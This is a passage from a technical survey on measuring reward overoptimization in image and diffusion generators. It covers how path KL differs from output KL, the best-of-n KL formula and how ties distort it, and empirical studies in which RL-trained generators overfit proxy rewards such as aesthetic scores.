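The distance d calculated from path KL is nearly three times its true value at the weakest setting and almost exactly right at a strength of 10. A gold-reward curve plotted against it would seem to start rising late and then climb too steeply. A researcher could easily mistake this distortion for a sign that the curve follows a different formula.

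Path KL can even rank two models in the wrong order. Dong and colleagues also tested a method that holds path KL near a chosen budget. On the same data, raising the budget from 2.5 to 3 nats raised path KL from 2.38 to 2.89, while output KL fell from 2.25 to 0.87. The method controls path KL well, but the formulas use output KL. In a separate test with up to 16 dimensions, output KL was always at least about 40% of path KL, so the bound was still of some use. These datasets are tiny compared with pictures, and the ratios for an image generator could be quite different.

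### Generators with no random steps

A flow-matching generator normally takes deterministic steps, so v is zero and each picture is a fixed function of the one before it. If training changes the velocity at all, the optimized generator moves to a point that the reference model would never reach from the same place, and the path KL is infinite. The output KL can still be finite, as in the Gaussian example, where it stays at 0.5 nats however small v becomes.

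Researchers can estimate the output KL directly from the exact output density of a deterministic flow. Dong and colleagues did this for their artificial datasets, using thousands of samples. The calculation needs great precision for a real picture. If a picture has 250,000 numbers and the log density is off by 0.0001 nats for each, the total error could reach 25 nats, more than the whole range of many overoptimization curves. Some of the error would cancel between the two models, but not necessarily all of it.

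RL methods usually add noise instead. The best-known version, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the deterministic flow with a random process that, in theory, has the same distribution of pictures at every noise level. Each step adds Gaussian noise and a correction to the velocity that removes the extra noise on average. *CrystalGRPO* (2026) uses the same conversion for a generator of crystal structures.

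Let t be the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished picture. Liu and colleagues set the noise strength to a√(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant that the user chooses. Substituting this into their formula for the KL of a step of size Δt gives

step KL = (Δt/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖difference in velocity‖².

The 1/a term appears because the same change is easier to detect when there is less noise. The a/2 term comes from the correction, which also depends on the velocity. Their combined effect is smallest at a = √2, the setting that makes the output independent of the starting noise.

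| Noise setting a | (a/2 + 1/a)² | Path KL relative to a = √2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 3.16 | 1.6 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 1 |

For the same change in velocity, lowering the noise setting a from √2 to 0.7, the value Liu and colleagues use, raises the path KL by about 60%. Lowering it from √2 to 0.1 raises the path KL fiftyfold. A paper that reports KL for a flow model therefore needs to report the noise setting too.

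The factor (1 − t)/t also gives later steps more weight. A velocity change at t = 0.1, when the picture is nearly finished, counts 81 times as much as an equal change at t = 0.9. The early steps usually settle a picture's layout, and the late ones its texture. A reward that favours a certain texture can therefore produce a much higher path KL than one that favours a certain layout, even if people would say the layout reward changed the pictures more.

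*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and varies the starting noise instead of adding noise to the steps. It calculates the probabilities that RL needs from the distances between the resulting sequences. These are probabilities of choosing among a small set of neighbours, so a KL calculated from them would be neither the path KL nor the output KL.

### Step count and guidance

In the Gaussian example the number of steps cancels out, so ten steps and forty give the same path KL. The cancellation is less exact in real samplers, because each step treats the velocity as constant while the picture is changing. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang et al., 2026) shows that this approximation makes the standard sampler leave too much noise in the picture, even with a perfect network that always makes the same picture.

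A single step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 should leave a noise level of 0.4. By their formula, it leaves about 0.415 with a = 0.7, which is 4% too high, and 0.49 with a = √2, which is 22% too high. Steps a quarter as long reduce the error of a single step at a = √2 to about 1%. The noise setting that brings path KL closest to output KL therefore also needs the smallest steps.

Coefficient-preserving sampling reduces this error by keeping the noise at its nominal level, but Zou and colleagues prove that it can make the outputs less varied than they should be. Their own sampler reduces the error by holding the network's estimate of the clean picture fixed during each step and solving the rest of the equation exactly.

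The number of sampling steps matters for KL because the reference model is a network together with a sampler. Liu and colleagues train with 10 steps but generate with 40. They measure KL during training on the 10-step generator, while people judge pictures from the 40-step one. A sound experiment would measure both axes of the curve with the same sampler.

Guidance can change path KL by an even larger factor. A generator with classifier-free guidance makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. With a guidance scale of w, the prediction it uses is

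w × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it).

If training changes only the prediction made with the prompt, a guidance scale of w multiplies that change by w and the path KL at each step by w², or 25 when w = 5. If training changes the predictions with and without the prompt by the same amount, w cancels and guidance doesn't amplify the change. Most training probably falls between these cases, and the balance could shift during a run. The optimized generator and the reference model should at least use the same guidance scale, and researchers should calculate the KL from the guided predictions if people will rate guided pictures.

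Autoregressive image generators can also use guidance. Guidance changes their token probabilities, but these still sum to one, so the token-by-token calculation remains exact for the guided generator.

### Outputs the reference model would never make

KL contains the logarithm of p(x)/q(x), so it is infinite if the optimized generator has a nonzero chance of producing outputs that have zero probability under the reference model. Language models rarely have this problem because their networks give every token some probability, but it can arise if the reference model's sampler excludes all but the most likely tokens.

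KL divergence can become very large for pictures because a reference model's pictures may vary a lot in some directions, such as lighting or pose, and hardly at all in others. Suppose they vary in one direction with a standard deviation of 0.01. A shift of 0.1 in that direction then adds 0.1²/(2 × 0.01²) = 50 nats, and for the same shift, the KL grows without bound as the standard deviation approaches zero. Fan and colleagues note that RL can find a distribution with a very different support (range of possible outputs), whereas supervised training on the original model's pictures only imitates examples within the old range. Whether denoising makes this kind of drift more likely is a separate question, discussed later.

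If every step adds the same Gaussian noise under both models, the path KL is finite in any practical case, so the output KL is finite too. This is no longer guaranteed if the sampler adds no noise in its last step. Even a finite KL can be far beyond the useful part of the curve, where the peak and the decline are a few nats apart.

Best-of-n avoids the problem because it only selects from the reference model's own outputs, and its KL can be calculated from n. Rejection sampling also avoids it, by drawing outputs from the reference model and accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward. Anil and colleagues show that the accepted outputs follow the optimal distribution for a KL-penalized objective with a transformed reward, so the method limits the output KL without calculating a density.

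For a yes/no reward, the output KL of the accepted outputs is minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate. If 5% of pictures pass, the KL is about 3 nats. A new generator trained on those pictures may have a different KL because it copies them imperfectly.

### Masked diffusion language models

Text generators that fill in blanks have the same problem, because there are too many possible filling orders to calculate a text's exact probability.

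The usual substitute for the true log probability is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is never higher than it. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) estimate the ELBO by choosing a random number of tokens to hide, hiding that many at random, and adding up the model's log probabilities for the hidden tokens. They multiply this sum by the text's length divided by the number of hidden tokens, and average the results over several random choices.

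Estimating KL requires the difference between two log probabilities, and the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true value. If the ELBO is 3 nats too low for the optimized generator and 5 nats too low for the reference model, the estimated difference is 2 nats too high. If those errors are reversed, it is 2 nats too low.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ou and colleagues regard the ELBO as a tight and effective substitute. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDSD* that the gap is large enough to bias training and sometimes make it collapse. For an overoptimization curve, a large gap would be harmless if it were the same for both models, so the main question is whether training changes the gap.

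Tang and colleagues also object more fundamentally that the ELBO describes a different distribution from the one that produces the text. The ELBO describes a generator that fills in blanks in random order, but in practice generators tend to first fill in the blanks where their predictions are most confident.

*Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) proves that path KL is an upper bound on the output KL for masked diffusion, as it is for pictures. Raajesh and colleagues point out that each step involves two decisions, which tokens to write and which positions to keep. If the positions are random, their probabilities are the same for both models and cancel, leaving only the token terms. If each model always keeps its most confident positions, the optimized generator can take a path that the reference model never would, and the path KL can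 be infinite, as it is for a deterministic flow. Raajesh and colleagues use a similar solution to the one for flows. They choose positions at random, with confident ones more likely, so that every choice has a nonzero probability.

### Estimators made for training

Once the log probabilities or their substitutes are available, there are several ways to turn them into a KL estimate. Let ℓ be the log probability of a sampled text under the optimized generator minus its log probability under the reference model. *MDPO* (2025) sets out three common estimators:

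- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

With exact probabilities, the average of k1 is the true KL, but individual values can be negative and vary a lot. k2 and k3 are never negative. When Ou and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model on Sudoku, k1 made training collapse and k3 kept the model from learning, while k2 worked well. The exponential in k3 can become very large for long texts. If the reference model's ELBO is higher by 0.1 nats per token over 256 tokens, k3 is more than 100 billion for that text. *d2* (2025) applies the k3 formula to each token and adds the results, so it never exponentiates the difference for the whole text.

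The best estimator for training can be a poor one for drawing a curve. For a shifted Gaussian, ℓ has an average of K and a variance of 2K, where K is the true KL, so the average of k2 is K + K²/2. That is 0.625 when the true value is 0.5, which is tolerable, but 60 when the true value is 10. This drifting error is harmful because it stretches the far end of the horizontal axis much more than the beginning. A researcher could train with k2 and plot the average of k1 over many texts.

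Random masking adds noise to ℓ, so both models should be evaluated with the same masks to cancel much of it. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses shared masks in this way. With independent masks, two identical models would seem to differ. If the noise in ℓ had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the k2 estimate of KL would average 2 nats when the true value was zero.

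### Alternatives to KL

Because KL is awkward to measure for denoising generators, another distance might be a suitable substitute. The main candidates keep different properties of KL. In the table, the Gaussian example has a shift of m, and the feature distance uses the output itself as its only feature.

| Measure | What it needs | Value in the Gaussian example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
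| Output KL | Densities of outputs | m²/2 | The square-root ceiling |
| Path KL | Densities of steps | m²/(2v) | The ceiling, but looser |
| Chi-squared divergence | Densities of outputs | e^(m²) − 1 | A ceiling that needs only a finite variance |
| Squared Fréchet distance | Samples and an encoder | m² | Differences the encoder can detect, but no ceiling |

Chi-squared divergence is the average of (p/q)² under the reference model, minus one. It gives a ceiling without any assumption about Gaussian-like tails:

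gain ≤ (standard deviation of the reward) × √(chi-squared divergence).

For the earlier toy generator of muted, natural and vivid pictures, the chi-squared divergence is 1.87, which gives a ceiling of 0.92. This ceiling is closer to the actual gain of 0.8 than the KL ceiling of 1.08 is.

Chi-squared divergence also rises much more than KL when rare outputs become more common. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the share of one-in-a-billion outputs to 1% gives a KL of only about 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Limiting chi-squared divergence would therefore prevent that kind of runaway proxy reward, as long as the reward has finite variance.

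The same sensitivity makes it even less practical for denoising. It needs the same unavailable densities, and computing it over whole denoising sequences instead of outputs increases it exponentially. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 1, it is 1.72 for outputs but about 22,000 for sequences at v = 0.1. The fitted formulas also wouldn't keep their form unless someone first converted it back to something like KL.

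Another option is to compare the two networks' predictions directly. Fan and colleagues use the squared difference between denoising predictions as a penalty in one of their supervised methods. The penalty stays finite for deterministic samplers and takes little compute. But it measures how much the networks differ, not how much their distributions of pictures differ, and autoregressive generators have no equivalent.

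Feature-space distances can be computed from samples alone. An encoder turns each output into a list of numbers, and the distance compares the lists from the two models. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares their means and covariances. It stays finite when outputs fall outside the reference model's support, and it is computed the same way for token-by-token and denoising generators. In the Gaussian example it equals m, which is proportional to d, so the fitted formulas would keep their form. A change in the spread of the outputs could break this proportionality.

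This distance has the disadvantage of depending on the encoder. If the encoder doesn't capture a flaw that raises the reward model's score, the generator can change a lot without much effect on the distance. Distances from picture and music encoders are also in different units, so comparing media would still require rescaling by the peak.

Best-of-n could help calibrate such a distance. A researcher could measure the feature distance between the reference model's ordinary outputs and its best-of-n outputs at several values of n, for which the KL is known, and use the results to convert feature distances into nats. The conversion would be reliable for RL only if RL moved outputs in roughly the same directions as best-of-n does, and only up to the few nats that best-of-n can reach.

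## Best-of-n sampling as a test for any generator

Researchers can calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n output and the generator's original output without any probabilities from the generator. This makes best-of-n the easiest optimizer to compare across text, images and sound, and across token-by-token and denoising generators.

To see why, let u again be an output's proxy rank, from 0 to 1. Without ties, a random draw is equally likely to have any rank. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n · u^(n−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n · u^(n−1), which is the ratio p(x)/q(x) in the definition of KL. Taking its logarithm and averaging over winners gives

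KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

For a random draw, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest −log u of the n draws, and the smallest of n such variables has a mean of 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula depends only on how the samples rank by score, so image size, sampler and score units don't affect it, as long as the samples are drawn independently and selection happens after they are finished. It holds even for a flow model with deterministic steps.

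Ranks also determine how often the proxy scores the winner above a fresh draw from the reference model. Without ties, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 94% at n = 16. If people preferred the winner in only 60% of comparisons, the proxy would have overestimated the win rate by 34 percentage points, a measure that can be compared between songs and photographs.

### Why ties break the formula

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

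Drawing the same output twice matters little in practice. Beirami and colleagues prove that when every output has its own score, the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. With 128 draws and no output more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.00003 nats. Different pictures often get the same score, which is a bigger problem.

Suppose an object detector checks whether a picture contains four apples, and 20% of the reference model's pictures pass. Once one picture passes, sampling more can't improve the score.

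| Draws | KL from the formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.61 |

The true KL can't exceed −log 0.2 = 1.61 nats. In a plot of quality against the formula's KL, quality would level off after 16 draws because selection has no differences left to act on. A reader might mistake this for evidence that the detector resists overoptimization.

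A ten-point scale can still produce ties. In *Flash-BoN*, a vision-language model graded pictures from 1 to 10, and more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest score. For about 30% of prompts, at least 20 pictures shared that score, so the final choice was effectively random.

Researchers can correct the KL using only the scores. If a fraction F of outputs score at or below a given value and a fraction G score below it, the best of n draws has that score with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, compared with F − G for a single draw. If ties are broken at random, the KL between these two distributions is the true value. Estimating F and G well takes many draws, especially for the highest scores.

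Another option is to break the ties with a second judgment, as *Flash-BoN* does with head-to-head comparisons and the Elo rating system from chess. The winner then depends on which other pictures are in the pool, so a picture no longer has a fixed rank. The formula is still an upper bound for any rule that picks one of n independent draws. The chosen picture can belong to a given set only if at least one of the draws does, and always taking the top of a strict ranking already concentrates probability as much as that limit allows.

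### How far image experiments have gone

| Draws | KL (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 96 | 3.6 | 1.89 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 1.96 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues tested their language-model formula up to 60,000 draws. The image experiments described below stop at 64 to 256 draws, which covers less than half of that range in nats and about two-thirds of it in d. Matching the full range on a benchmark of 200 prompts would take 12 million images.

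This matters because a short range may contain no peak. With the example coefficients used earlier (α = 1 and β = 0.25), gold reward peaks at about 147 draws, so an experiment with 128 draws would show only improvement. An experiment with 128 draws would reach twice the peak distance only if gold reward peaked at about 6 draws, which is likely only with a poor proxy.

### Selecting with one score and judging with another

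*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* reports how several scores change when only one of them is used to select the image. The generator was FLUX.1-dev with a deterministic sampler, so selecting among images meant selecting among starting noises. The search budget was 2,880 network evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 candidates at 30 evaluations each.

The prompts came from DrawBench, a varied set of 200 prompts. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the chosen pictures from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy and visual quality. The last column gives the average.

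| Score used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for aesthetics lowered CLIPScore, and selecting for CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score. The paper calls this "verifier hacking", but both falls are small and the Gemini grade rose in every case, so the results look more like a trade-off between two qualities than overoptimization. The table gives results only for 1 and 96 draws, so a grade could have risen above 86.0 at 20 draws and then fallen back.

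A second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, showed a larger side effect. It measures whether a picture has the requested colours, shapes, textures and arrangement. Choosing the picture with the highest aesthetic score from 64 candidates lowered the texture result from 0.629 to 0.583, although it slightly raised the result for spatial relations. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a wooden chair scores no higher when the prompt asks for one.

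The last row of the table shows selection by average rank on the three scores within each pool. As with the Elo ratings, a picture's rank depends on the others in its pool, so 3.6 nats is an upper bound on the KL for this row.

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) provides some comparable evidence from a token-by-token image generator. It used eight different scores to guide a beam search, which keeps several partial pictures and extends the best ones. Each score improved most when it guided the search, and a combination of all eight had the best average ranking. This matches the FLUX results. But search with any of the eight improved on the unsearched generator across the metrics, whereas some scores fell for FLUX. The prompts and search method also differed, so this isn't good evidence that token-by-token generators are safer.

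### Selecting from a generator after RL

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, asked whether an image generator improved through RL keeps its advantage when users generate many images and keep the best. They mainly studied SD3.5-M, a medium-sized flow model from the Stable Diffusion family, and compared the original with versions trained by up to four RL methods. They generated 128 images per prompt and estimated best-of-n results for every smaller n by averaging over all subsets of size n.

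The trained versions beat the original with a single draw in all three kinds of task, but their advantage changed differently as n grew:

- **Following complex prompts:** the advantage shrank and then reversed. The generators had trained on GenEval and faced the harder GenEval 2.
- **Writing text in pictures:** the advantage shrank but stayed positive, as both versions approached the maximum score.
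- **Human preference:** the advantage stayed about the same. The generators had trained on PickScore, and HPSv2 judged the pictures.

The reversal on GenEval 2 is clear in the results for the officially released Flow-GRPO version.

| Draws | Original SD3.5-M | After Flow-GRPO | After QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
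| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

QUPO is Wang and Ying's own method. The original generator overtakes the Flow-GRPO version between 16 and 32 draws. The best-of-n formula gives the same KL for every column in a row, but the KL is measured from that column's own generator. The Flow-GRPO pictures chosen from 128 draws are 3.9 nats from the trained generator's distribution, and their distance from the original generator's distribution is unknown.

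Wang and Ying explain the pattern with a theorem about quantiles. Let ΔQ(u) be the trained version's score at quantile u minus the original's score at the same quantile, averaged over prompts. The advantage of the trained version with n draws is then

∫ ΔQ(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The weight is the density of the winner's rank again. With one draw, every quantile counts equally. With 128, the top 1% of quantiles has 72% of the weight.

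For example, suppose training adds 0.06 to the score at every quantile below the 98th and subtracts 0.03 above it. With one draw, the trained version scores 0.058 higher on average. With the best of about 54 draws, the two versions are level, and with the best of 128, the trained version is 0.023 behind. The measured quantiles on GenEval 2 had this general shape, with gains over most of the range and losses near the top.

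The losses were largest on the hardest prompts, which had nine or ten elements to get right. On these, training barely changed the result for a single draw, and all four methods did worse than the original model at 128 draws. RL seems to have improved typical pictures while making the rare fully correct ones even less common.

Stopping training earlier didn't help. At checkpoints with a GenEval score of 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the released Flow-GRPO version, the trained generators had already fallen behind the original by the fourth draw. Loss of variety is only part of the explanation. The Flow-GRPO version's pictures for a prompt were less varied than the original's, but so were the QUPO version's, and that version was still ahead of the original at 128 draws. QUPO rewards the generator for the expected best of several pictures as well as for the average one. When the team kept the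 same training setup but rewarded only the average picture, the trained generator again fell behind the original as the number of draws grew.

In the main experiments, the same score both selected and evaluated the pictures, so these curves don't measure overoptimization by best-of-n. The expected highest score can never fall as n grows, so the curves could not peak and then decline. The experiments measure how RL changes the upper tail of the scores, not the gap between a proxy and a gold reward.

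Wang and Ying ran one check in which Qwen3.5-9B selected the pictures and a separate model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored them. The trained versions still fell behind the original, so the result doesn't depend on using one model for both jobs. But both models answered questions about the objects, counts and relations in the prompt, so a distorted picture with the right contents could still be selected and score well.

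The reversal also appeared in BAGEL, a model that handles both text and pictures. With 64 draws, the original scored 0.717 and the RL-trained version 0.689. Wang and Ying describe BAGEL's architecture as qualitatively different, but it still makes pictures by denoising, after first writing reasoning tokens. The reversal therefore needs to be tested on a generator that makes pictures token by token.

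### Selecting before the picture is finished

With a denoising generator, a researcher can select early by scoring the network's estimate of the finished picture at any step. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, treat such selection methods as one family. Each method keeps a set of partial pictures, scores them, decides which to continue, and runs the next denoising step. Best-of-n is the special case in which all the pictures continue to the end.

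Early estimates are blurry, so reward models trained on sharp pictures score them unreliably. Later estimates are easier to score, but by then the layout has settled and selection can't change much. Su and colleagues therefore start with many partial pictures, gradually reduce the number, and give the reward little influence at first.

The best-of-n formula doesn't apply to methods that select among candidates during denoising. Suppose a method tries four versions of every step and continues from the one with the highest score. Each choice adds at most 0.64 nats to the path KL, so 30 steps add at most about 19 nats. Best-of-4 uses the same number of denoising evaluations, but its KL is at most 0.64 nats. The output KL of the stepwise method is at most about 19 nats and probably much less, because many of the choices make little difference to the finished picture.

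In a close equivalent for text, a language model writes several versions of the next block of words and keeps the best. Beirami and colleagues also derive KL bounds for this method and report that it generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL with about a tenth as many draws. For text, unlike for pictures, summing the KL over the blocks gives the KL of the output.

Sequential Monte Carlo, the main method that Su and colleagues build on, also differs from best-of-n in that its target distribution depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. It randomly chooses which partial pictures to continue, favoring those with higher scores. Its target is the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty, which reweights outputs by exp(λ · reward). If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the KL of that solution is λ²σ²/2, so doubling every score quadruples the KL, while best-of-n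 would still choose the same pictures.

In practice, the method uses a limited number of partial pictures and may return the highest-scoring one at the end, so even λ²σ²/2 is only approximate. The method also needs a sampler that adds noise, because with deterministic steps two copies of a partial picture would produce the same final picture.

Early selection doesn't necessarily produce better pictures either. *Flash-BoN* found that plain best-of-n matched or beat several guided searches when given the same running time, because scoring partial pictures is slow.

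### The missing experiment

No study appears to have fitted the best-of-n formula outside text using a gold reward separate from the score that selects the outputs. In the closest study, Kim and colleagues used five reward models to choose from 16, 64 and 256 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion v2.1. In the examples they show, the pictures chosen using BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, get worse as n increases. Some of those chosen using CLIP also look less realistic at higher n.

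People judged the results for 90 prompts, but they compared different reward models at the same n. They never compared choices from 16 pictures with choices from 256, so we can't tell from their votes where quality peaked. They also saw the top four pictures instead of only the winner. A random pick from the top four of 256 has a KL of about 3.7 nats, compared with 4.5 for the winner.

The same team's human-labelled benchmark, with 50 pictures for each prompt, shows the early part of the curve more clearly. On the counting prompts, BLIP-2 had an average precision of 0.570 for its top 5 pictures and 0.519 for its top 25. The other reward models also did better on their top 5 than their top 25, in every category of prompt. So even with a weak proxy, prompt matching was still improving near the top of a pool of 50, though these results don't cover larger pools.

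Researchers could use those labels as a human gold reward for prompt matching. They could then plot a best-of-n curve for any image reward model, up to 50 draws (2.9 nats), without generating new images.

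## Evidence from image generators

Most experiments on overoptimization in images train the generator instead of selecting among its pictures. In these experiments, other measures of quality often fall as the proxy reward rises. Few of them track KL, and no one appears to have fitted either language-model formula to an image generator.

### Training on aesthetic scores

Several of these experiments use the LAION aesthetic predictor as the proxy. Its score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a generator can stop following prompts without losing any reward.

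Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *PRDP* with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. They trained the generator with DDPO, a policy-gradient method with no KL penalty, and after 250 epochs it made similar pictures for every animal. They then tried their own method, PRDP, which takes pairs of pictures for the same prompt and trains the generator so that the changes in the log probabilities of their denoising sequences predict the difference in their rewards. A generator that predicts these differences perfectly is also the optimal solution to RL with a path KL penalty.

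With a penalty weight of 0.1, PRDP failed in the same way as DDPO and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With a weight of 10, the pictures still matched their prompts, and the aesthetic score was well above the original generator's. Two held-out metrics that take the prompt into account, HPSv2 and PickScore, rose as the weight increased. The comparison shows that a weak penalty allows a decline, but it varies the penalty weight and doesn't follow a single run as scores rise to a peak and then fall.

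Deng and colleagues also trained the same generator with DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, using HPSv2 as the reward, and the pictures became irrelevant to the prompts or turned into noise. The HPSv2 score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.269 to 0.246, so this was a breakdown of training rather than overoptimization. A researcher who tracked only held-out quality could have confused the two. Deng and colleagues suspect that DDPO needs a good estimate of the average reward for each prompt, which it can't get when each prompt appears only about five times. DDPO without these per-prompt averages was also unstable on a set of 45 prompts, which supports their explanation.

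*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) plots prompt matching and variety against the proxy reward reached by each method of training Stable Diffusion v1.5. Two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT, reached high aesthetic scores, but their prompt matching and variety dropped sharply. DDPO never reached comparable scores and quickly lost variety.

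Their own method, SQDF, combines reward gradients with a KL penalty. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished picture, scores the estimate, and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the step. Early steps get less weight because their estimates are less reliable. The team varied the KL weight for SQDF and for KL-penalized versions of DDPO and DRaFT to get a curve of quality against proxy reward for each method. SQDF had the best trade-off at most points. The same kind of penalty can therefore give quite different trade-offs with different optimizers.

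Methods with similar proxy rewards can overoptimize to very different degrees. In a separate experiment, the methods had access to only a limited number of aesthetic scores, so most of them trained against a learned imitation of the aesthetic predictor. One version of an earlier method, SEIKO, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80, and the corresponding version of SQDF reached 7.87. On ImageReward, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, SEIKO scored −1.69 and SQDF scored 1.14. Both methods use a KL penalty, but only SEIKO overoptimized badly.

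This experiment partly resembles the original language-model study, because the aesthetic predictor labels the training data for a learned proxy and could serve as a synthetic gold reward. But the results include only the final scores.

A better trade-off can also be hard to distinguish from weaker optimization. The full version of SQDF had an aesthetic score of 7.87 and scored 0.58 on one measure of variety. Removing one component changed these scores to 7.10 and 0.62, while removing a different component instead changed them to 8.06 and 0.56. The three versions may be at different points on the same trade-off curve.

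### Comparing methods at the same score

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, dealt with this problem by training each method until its aesthetic score was close to 6. They again used Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their method, SGPO, rewards early denoising steps for moving away from the noise, middle steps for the aesthetic score and some variety, and late steps for staying close to the original generator's picture.

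| Method | Aesthetic (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Fréchet distance | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

For the same gain in aesthetic score, DDPO moved about twice as far as SGPO in Fréchet distance, which is apparently measured from the original generator's pictures. Two generators with the same proxy reward can therefore be at very different distances from the reference model, which is one reason proxy reward is a poor substitute for KL on the horizontal axis.

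Yan and colleagues also measured quality at a range of aesthetic scores. SGPO performed well at scores below 7 and declined slightly at higher scores, which the team attributes to unavoidable overoptimization. PickScore and ImageReward were above their starting values at an aesthetic score of 6, so together the results suggest that quality rises and then falls. HPSv2 was already slightly below its starting value at 6, so the peak's position depends on the held-out metric.

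*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) instead compared methods at equal levels of image variety, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and CLIPScore. As the reward increased, pictures from DDPO and a related method became more cartoonish and over-saturated, while those from the paper's own method stayed photorealistic. Like the other trade-off studies, this one shows a recognizable failure in its pictures but does not plot it against KL.

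### Held-out scores can disagree

An experiment in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* shows how much the choice of held-out metric matters. It trained a generator only to raise its CLIP score and tracked its scores on three other reward models. The table gives the percentage change in each score from the original generator.

| Training steps | CLIP (proxy) | ICT | HPS | HP |
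|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | +3.40 | +0.26 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 300 | +6.56 | +4.45 | −2.58 | −1.00 |
| 400 | +7.27 | +6.16 | −2.78 | −4.38 |

ICT and HP are the best of the four at predicting human preferences, with accuracies of 87.6% and 88.5%, but they moved in opposite directions. Someone who used ICT as the gold reward would report steady improvement, while someone who used HP would report overoptimization almost from the start. Both conclusions could be right, because ICT mainly measures how well the picture matches the prompt, while HP mainly measures how much people like it.

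The two scores that fell did so at different times, HPS mostly between steps 200 and 300 and HP mostly between steps 300 and 400. Neither visibly rose first. The RL formula always starts with a rise, so it could fit these curves only if the peak came too early to see. Training steps are also a poor substitute for distance here, because almost nothing changed in the first 100 steps.

### One penalty weight, very different results

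In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tested how strong the KL penalty on a generator should be. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with DRaFT, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward and eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced high-quality pictures at a weight of 10, but version 1.4 broke down at that weight and produced its best-looking pictures at 0.1.

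Jena and colleagues conclude that the same penalty weight can't work for every architecture. But both of their generators work by denoising, and they note that the two share the same underlying network design and differ mainly in size and in the extra information they receive. They also used different samplers and guidance scales for the two generators. The result is therefore a reason for caution about copying a penalty weight from one generator to another, but it doesn't show how denoising compares with token-by-token generation.

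The breakdown is also an odd example of overoptimization. A stronger penalty should keep the generator closer to the reference model, so a generator that fails under a strong penalty has probably become unstable for a reason other than overoptimization.

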